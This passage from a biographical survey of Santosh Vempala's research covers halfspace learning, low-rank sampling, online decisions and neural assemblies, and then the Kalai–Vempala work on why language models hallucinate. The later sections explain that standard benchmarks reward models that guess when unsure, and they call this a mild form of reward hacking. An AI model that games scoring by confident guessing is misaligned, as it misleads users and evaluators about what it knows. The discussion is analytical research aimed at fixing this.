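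Many rules combine several halfspaces. A benefit might require income and savings below set limits and an age above a minimum, so eligible people lie in the intersection of three halfspaces. For arbitrary data, finding even two halfspaces whose intersection fits the labels is NP-hard.

Vempala's 1997 algorithm avoids this obstacle by assuming correct labels and data spread over a ball, with a density that is nowhere extremely high or low. It uses the fact that only a few directions affect a point's label. With k halfspaces in n dimensions, the vectors perpendicular to their boundaries span at most k dimensions, and moving a point perpendicular to that span does not change its label.

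To find the relevant directions, the algorithm considers all flat boundaries through the origin that have every positive example on one side. The vectors perpendicular to these boundaries form a cone, which is almost flat in the irrelevant directions. The algorithm measures the cone's width along many random lines and sets aside the direction where it is narrowest. It repeats this among the directions at right angles to those already set aside, until only k dimensions remain. In those k dimensions, a fine grid of candidate halfspaces is small enough to search, and the algorithm keeps a small set that fits the examples.

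According to the thesis, the running time is polynomial in n but exponential in k, so the method is efficient for k up to about log n/log log n. With a million dimensions, that is about five halfspaces, ignoring constant factors. An earlier algorithm by Blum and Kannan took time doubly exponential in k and required uniformly distributed data. In *Learning Convex Concepts from Gaussian Distributions with PCA* (2010), Vempala gave an algorithm for learning any convex set whose boundary depends on only k directions, assuming that the data follow a Gaussian distribution.

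### Approximating a matrix from a few rows

Large tables often contain much repetition. A table of ratings by a million customers for 100,000 products has 100 billion entries. But if customers' tastes are mixtures of ten typical patterns, each row is a combination of the same ten rows, and 11 million numbers describe the whole table. Such a matrix has rank 10. Real tables only come close to this, so the task is to find the matrix of rank k nearest to a given matrix A. The standard method, the singular value decomposition, finds it but is slow for very large matrices.

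Frieze, Kannan and Vempala (1998), in *Fast Monte-Carlo Algorithms for finding low-rank approximations*, showed that a small random sample of a matrix's rows is enough to find a low-rank approximation of it. Their algorithm picks each row with probability proportional to its squared length, the sum of the squares of its entries. It then samples columns from the chosen rows in a similar way, which leaves a small matrix whose size depends only on the target rank k and the error allowed. The algorithm uses the main patterns of this small matrix to build an approximation D of the full one.

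The algorithm samples rows with probability proportional to their squared length, so it finds the heavy ones. A uniform sample would almost certainly miss a single row that held nearly all the weight of a million-row matrix. The algorithm then divides each sampled row by a factor that corrects for the bias. The patterns it looks for depend on AᵀA, the sum over all rows of each row's products with itself. After the correction, every sampled row contributes a term of the same size, and the average of s terms has a typical error of at most ‖A‖²/√s, where ‖A‖² is the sum of all squared entries. With 10,000 sampled rows, the typical error is at most 1% of ‖A‖², however many rows the matrix has.

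The algorithm guarantees that, with high probability,

‖A − D‖² ≤ ‖A − A_k‖² + ε‖A‖²,

where A_k is the best approximation of rank k. Its running time depends on k, ε and the allowed chance of failure but not on the size of A, provided that it can sample by squared length. Setting up that sampling generally requires reading the whole matrix once. The algorithm also outputs only a short description of D, since writing out all the entries would take too long.

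The guarantee is weak when A is close to rank k. If the best approximation misses only 0.1% of ‖A‖² and ε is 1%, D may miss 1.1%, or 11 times as much. Deshpande and Vempala, in *Adaptive Sampling and Fast Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*, later reduced the error to 1 + ε times the best possible. They proved that every matrix has a set of at most 4k/ε + 2k log(k+1) rows whose combinations include such an approximation. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is fewer than 500 rows. But their algorithm for finding the approximation has to go through all the nonzero entries of the matrix.

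The 1998 method became important in quantum computing 20 years later. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash had designed a quantum algorithm that recommends products by sampling from a low-rank approximation of a ratings table. It was exponentially faster than any known algorithm for an ordinary, or classical, computer. Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match it. Tang instead found one that is only polynomially slower, described in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018).

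Tang noticed that the data structure that prepares the quantum algorithm's input also lets an ordinary computer sample by squared length. A version of the Frieze–Kannan–Vempala algorithm can therefore produce a short description of the low-rank approximation. Tang's algorithm then estimates how closely a customer's row matches each sampled row and uses those estimates to draw a recommendation, without writing out a full row. The running time grows with only the logarithm of the table's size but with about the twelfth power of the rank, so a rank of 10 gives a factor of about a trillion. Tang considered the algorithm infeasible in practice and attributed the large exponents mostly to the 1998 method, but expected better techniques to lower them.

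Researchers soon found similar classical algorithms for other quantum methods in linear algebra, and later work made them faster. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how fast they can become. For systems of linear equations with fixed accuracy and conditioning, the paper measures difficulty by ρ, the square root of ‖A‖² divided by the most that the matrix A can stretch a unit vector. Quantum algorithms need about ρ queries to the matrix, while the best classical algorithms based on sampling need about ρ⁴, and the paper proves that the exponent 4 cannot be lowered in the worst case. For ρ = 100, that is roughly 100 queries against 100 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Quantum computers therefore keep a substantial but not exponential advantage on these problems. The AI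 model GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main proof.

### Follow the perturbed leader

In 2003 Vempala and Kalai studied repeated decisions made without knowing the future, such as choosing a route to work each morning. The goal is to do almost as well over time as the best single option in hindsight, and the shortfall is called regret.

*Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) gives a simple example in which an obvious strategy, follow the leader, fails. The strategy picks whichever option has the smallest total loss so far. In the first round, option A has a loss of 0 and option B a loss of ½. After that, the losses alternate between 1 for A and 0 for B, and 0 for A and 1 for B. A leads after the first round, so the strategy picks A and loses 1. That puts B ahead by ½, so the strategy picks B and loses 1 again. This continues every round, so the strategy loses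 at least 999 over 1,000 rounds, while always choosing the same option loses about 500.

To fix this, Kalai and Vempala add a random amount to each option's total before choosing the lowest. Suppose the amounts are uniform between 0 and 22, drawn afresh each round. The real totals differ by only ½, so the noise makes each choice close to a coin flip. The strategy now picks the wrong option about 52% of the time instead of always, and its expected cost over 1,000 rounds is about 522. If one option is much better than the other, its lead eventually exceeds the noise and the strategy settles on it. More noise makes the choices harder to exploit, but the strategy then takes longer to settle on the better option.

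For noise between 0 and 1/ε, the expected regret after T rounds is at most εRAT + D/ε. R is the largest possible cost of a round, A is the largest possible sum of the costs that make up one round, and D measures how far apart two decisions can be. The best choice of ε gives

expected regret ≤ 2√(DRAT).

In the example, D = 2 and R = A = 1, so the bound is about 89 for 1,000 rounds, compared with an actual regret of about 22. Over a million rounds the bound rises to about 2,800, which is less than 0.003 per round.

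James Hannan had published a very similar strategy in 1957. Kalai and Vempala credit that work and thank the game theorist Sergiu Hart for pointing it out. Their main contribution was to show that the idea also works efficiently when there are too many options to list. In a city with a square grid of 20 by 20 blocks, there are about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners but only 840 street segments. Their algorithm keeps a running total for each segment, adds noise to each total and runs an ordinary shortest-path program. Keeping a separate weight for every route would be impractical, although researchers had already found efficient workarounds for this problem and several others. The perturbed-leader method applies whenever the total for an option is the sum of the totals for its parts and a fast program can find the best option in hindsight.

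The method needs the travel time on every segment after each round, including segments the driver did not use. Its guarantee is also relative only to the best fixed route. No algorithm can always come close to the best sequence of changing routes.

### Assemblies of neurons

Vempala has also used random projection to study how brains might compute. *Random Projection in the Brain and Computation with Assemblies of Neurons* (Papadimitriou and Vempala, 2019) analyzes a random projection after which only the k neurons with the strongest input fire, as researchers believe happens in the insect olfactory system. *Brain computation by assemblies of neurons* (Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues, 2020) builds on this idea with a model in which random synapses connect the neurons, and a synapse grows stronger when the neurons it links fire one after the other. Repeated stimulation then produces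 an assembly, a stable group of strongly connected neurons that could represent a word or a memory. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, operations on assemblies can carry out any computation. In *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain*, Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2025) simulated a closely related model and taught it nouns and verbs from about ten sentences per word in the vocabulary, then basic word order in a separate stage. Nobody knows whether real brains think or produce language this way. When the 2020 paper appeared, Papadimitriou told Medical Xpress (2020) that "the hard part", whether neuroscientists would look for evidence for or against the theory, was still to come.

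## Language models, Adam Kalai and AI safety

Vempala's work on language models came out of a much older collaboration with Adam Kalai. According to Vempala's CV, their first paper together appeared in 2000, when Kalai was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. It gave efficient algorithms for universal portfolios, a way of dividing money among stocks that does almost as well as the best fixed mix chosen in hindsight. Kalai finished the doctorate in 2001 and spent the next two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Vempala, during which they developed the perturbed-leader method for repeated decisions. They published a paper on simulated annealing for convex optimization in 2006. In 2018 they and Vempala's student Samira Samadi published a study of passwords that people can work out in their heads.

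Vempala and Kalai began working on language models in 2023. Kalai did that first work at Microsoft Research and had moved to OpenAI by the time the paper was published in 2024.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. The same model can predict the next word of an existing text or generate a new text, but a good prediction is not always good to generate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a chatbot that generates such sentences about real people will nearly always be wrong.

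Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text so that it predicts well, producing a base model. Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model that predicts well will produce false statements at a certain rate, even if every statement in its training text is true. The proof uses two ideas from statistics, calibration and counting rare events.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day also meets it. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to facts instead of words, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for all the statements it produces with about the same probability, that probability matches their average frequency in text of the kind it learned from.

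A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. Counting monofacts is a way to estimate how much the data leave out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher lists 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only bird of their species on the list. A bird picked at random from the list has a 20% chance of being a species not found among the other 999, so the next bird the birdwatcher sees has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

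Suppose the training data are a million documents that state one fact each, and 200,000 of these facts appear only once. About 20% of the facts in new text of the same kind will be missing from the training data, so a calibrated model has to give roughly 20% of its probability to statements that are not in the data. The training data don't show which of these statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

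This argument has one gap, because a calibrated model may group statements and give each the group's average probability, which could move some probability from unseen statements to seen ones. The proof shows that very little can move when unseen statements far outnumber seen ones.

The full bound holds with probability at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300·F/H − 7/√n.

M is the number of monofacts divided by n, the number of documents. C measures miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1, F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. In the example, M is 0.2 and the last term is 0.007. If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the term before it is 0.0003. A perfectly calibrated model therefore hallucinates at least 19.3% of the time. A miscalibration of 0.05 lowers the minimum to 14.3%, and at 0.2 the bound no longer rules out a model that never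 hallucinates.

The bound cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that memorizes the training facts. In this example, it repeats one of them 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It is very nearly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time. It would be useless as a language model, but it shows that calibration alone does not imply a higher rate.

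### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the data would help to predict. What someone ate for lunch is usually such a fact, unless they order the same thing every day. Arithmetic is excluded because a model can learn the rule for comparing two numbers and apply it to numbers it has never seen. The proof also assumes that documents are independent and contain at most one fact each, and that the model writes without a prompt. It does not cover answers such as "I don't know".

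The theorem does not explain invented references to books and articles, which were among the most notorious hallucinations when the paper appeared. Authors and institutions advertise their publications, so most titles appear in many places on the web and few are monofacts. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store so many titles. If so, a larger model or one that looks up references in a database could fix the problem.

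The theorem is also hard to check on a commercial model, because its notion of calibration requires adding up the probabilities of every possible wording of a fact, which is usually impractical. The paper reprints an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. That fits the theory, but the chart covers multiple-choice questions, where the model only chooses among a few letters. Kalai and Vempala expected experiments to be easier with artificial data in which each fact has one standard wording. Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns published an empirical study of hallucination, monofacts and miscalibration in 2025.

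Kalai and Vempala also acknowledge that hallucination might be less likely in practice than in their model, because real documents can contain several related facts. In that case, their lower bound would not apply.

### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and Vempala returned to the subject with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). For the paper's opening example, they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. The models gave three different titles and three different years, all wrong, and two named the wrong university.

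The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" answers to the theory. It also connects hallucination to classification, the subject of much of Vempala's earlier work on learning. The classification task is to judge whether a statement is valid, using a test set split equally between true statements drawn from the training distribution and plausible falsehoods picked uniformly at random.

Any language model can serve as the classifier. If there are E plausible falsehoods, it accepts a statement when the model would produce that statement with probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. With V valid statements, the theorem for a model without prompts is

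hallucination rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the difference between how often the model produces accepted statements and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof is short. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 5% of the falsehoods. The model produces each of these with probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least 5% of its output. Suppose the classifier also rejects true statements that make up 20% of ordinary text. Rejected statements must then make up about 20% of the model's output, give or take δ. The model produces each rejected statement with probability at most 1/E, so the true ones make up at most V/E of its output, and the rest are false. The hallucination rate is therefore at least about 25%. The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up half the test, so the classification error rate is half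 of 25%, or 12.5%.

This δ is much easier to measure than the miscalibration in the 2024 paper. An auditor can draw samples from the training data and from the model and compare the shares that pass the threshold. δ should also be small after pretraining. If the two shares differed, raising or lowering the probability of all accepted statements by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

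For arbitrary facts, the 2025 theorem gives nearly the same result as the 2024 one but applies in more cases. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the term 300·F/H in the 2024 bound would be about 0.8, which would make the bound useless. The corresponding term in the 2025 bound is 2/364, or about 0.005. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear only once, a perfectly calibrated base model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

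The connection to classification also applies to errors that don't involve rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The company's reasoning model R1 spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. A better model can avoid this kind of error, unlike errors about a stranger's birthday, which no model can work out from other people's birthdays.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

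After pretraining, developers adjust the model to answer questions helpfully and make fewer false statements. This post-training reduces hallucinations but has not eliminated them. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can gain a point and never loses one, so a model scores highest on average if it always guesses when unsure.

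Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 10 right. The second model scores higher on accuracy, 70% to 60%, although it gave 30 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including tests of science questions, mathematics and software repair. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination would not help much as long as the main tests continue to reward guessing.

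They propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence is above a given level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point on average, so the model does better to abstain. At 75% confidence, guessing and abstaining have the same average score. In the example above, the cautious model would keep its 60 points and the bold one would fall to −20.

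Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the rule should be open and that the main tests should adopt it. If the penalty is secret, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and different models will do best under different penalties. With an open rule, one model can do best at every confidence level by adjusting how often it answers. Vempala calls this "behavioral calibration", as quoted by Arize, an AI engineering company. Testers can check for it by changing the confidence threshold, t, and comparing how often the model is right and wrong.

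The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Georgia Tech describes the paper's remedy as "open rubrics", evaluations that state how they score each kind of response. The notes to the published code describe an experiment that tests four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The program gives each model every question under different instructions about abstaining, grades the answers, and uses repeated resampling to estimate whether chance could explain the differences.

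An experiment of this kind can show whether finished models respond to the stated rules, but not how a model would behave if its developers had used open rubrics throughout training, which is the change Kalai and colleagues want. The arithmetic of guessing is beyond dispute, though whether test scores are a main reason hallucinations persist depends on how strongly developers pursue those scores.

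An open rubric also requires a model to estimate reasonably well how likely its answers are to be right. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time will keep guessing at t = 0.75. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can adjust their answers to the threshold. They acknowledge that three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are crude, since some errors do far more harm than others and people express doubt in many ways. Giving a model a search engine reduces hallucinations, but when the search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

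### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Vempala told Georgia Tech in November 2026 that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". His papers appear to contradict this. The 2024 paper cautions against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and the 2025 paper describes it as inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 work, also denies the claim, on the grounds that models can abstain when uncertain.

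Most of the conflict disappears if Vempala was talking about base models. He gave calibration as the reason, and his theorems apply to calibrated models. He made the same distinction in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025), a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, saying that pretraining provably encourages hallucinations but that post-training could reduce them "all the way down to zero in principle".

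Under the 2025 theorem, a base model still hallucinates even when it can answer "I don't know", because a calibrated model abstains only about as often as the people who wrote its training text. If those people answer a certain kind of question 90% of the time and admit ignorance the other 10%, a base model will also answer about 90% of such questions, including many whose answers never appeared in its training text. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its δ would be 0.9, so the theorem would not apply to it. To stop hallucinating, a model has to abstain more often than the people it learned from, and post-training can teach it to do so.

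A system that never hallucinates is easy to build if it does not have to be very useful. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. The practical question is how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid false ones.

Vempala told Georgia Tech that until a model has seen all the information in the world, there is a chance that it "will have to guess". This is looser than his theorems. A base model does have to guess in this sense, but a chatbot trained to abstain does not, so the remark is a stronger claim than he has proved if it is taken to cover every chatbot.

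### Other work on language models and views on safety

Two of Vempala's recent doctoral students also worked with him on what language models can do. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025, he and Mirabel Reid proposed a scale for measuring how well people and AI models understand algorithms. His paper with Xinyuan Cao for STOC 2026, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, is about how training a model to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can help it over longer stretches of text. The hallucination papers, by contrast, are about the harm that good prediction can do.

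Vempala calls the research on hallucinations a small first step toward safer AI. He told Georgia Tech that researchers need to understand the dangers of AI and form principles about them, and that "rigorous principles emerge only when you write them down mathematically". He wants a precise model of how to improve AI performance while controlling risk. He took the same mathematical approach to the brain in his work on assemblies of neurons.

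He is now working with psychologists, philosophers and other experts on how to make AI behave ethically. Georgia Tech also lists reward hacking and self-improving systems among his interests. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers intended. A mild example is a model that guesses to raise its accuracy. No paper in his CV has any of these three topics in its title, so this work still seems to be mostly at the planning stage.

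Kalai has since left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to found the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. RESI aims to replace repeated patching in AI safety with exact definitions and provable guarantees, as cryptographers did for secret communication. Its founders argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that important kinds of failure are absent. Vempala's call for mathematical principles is close to this program, though he is not a founder.
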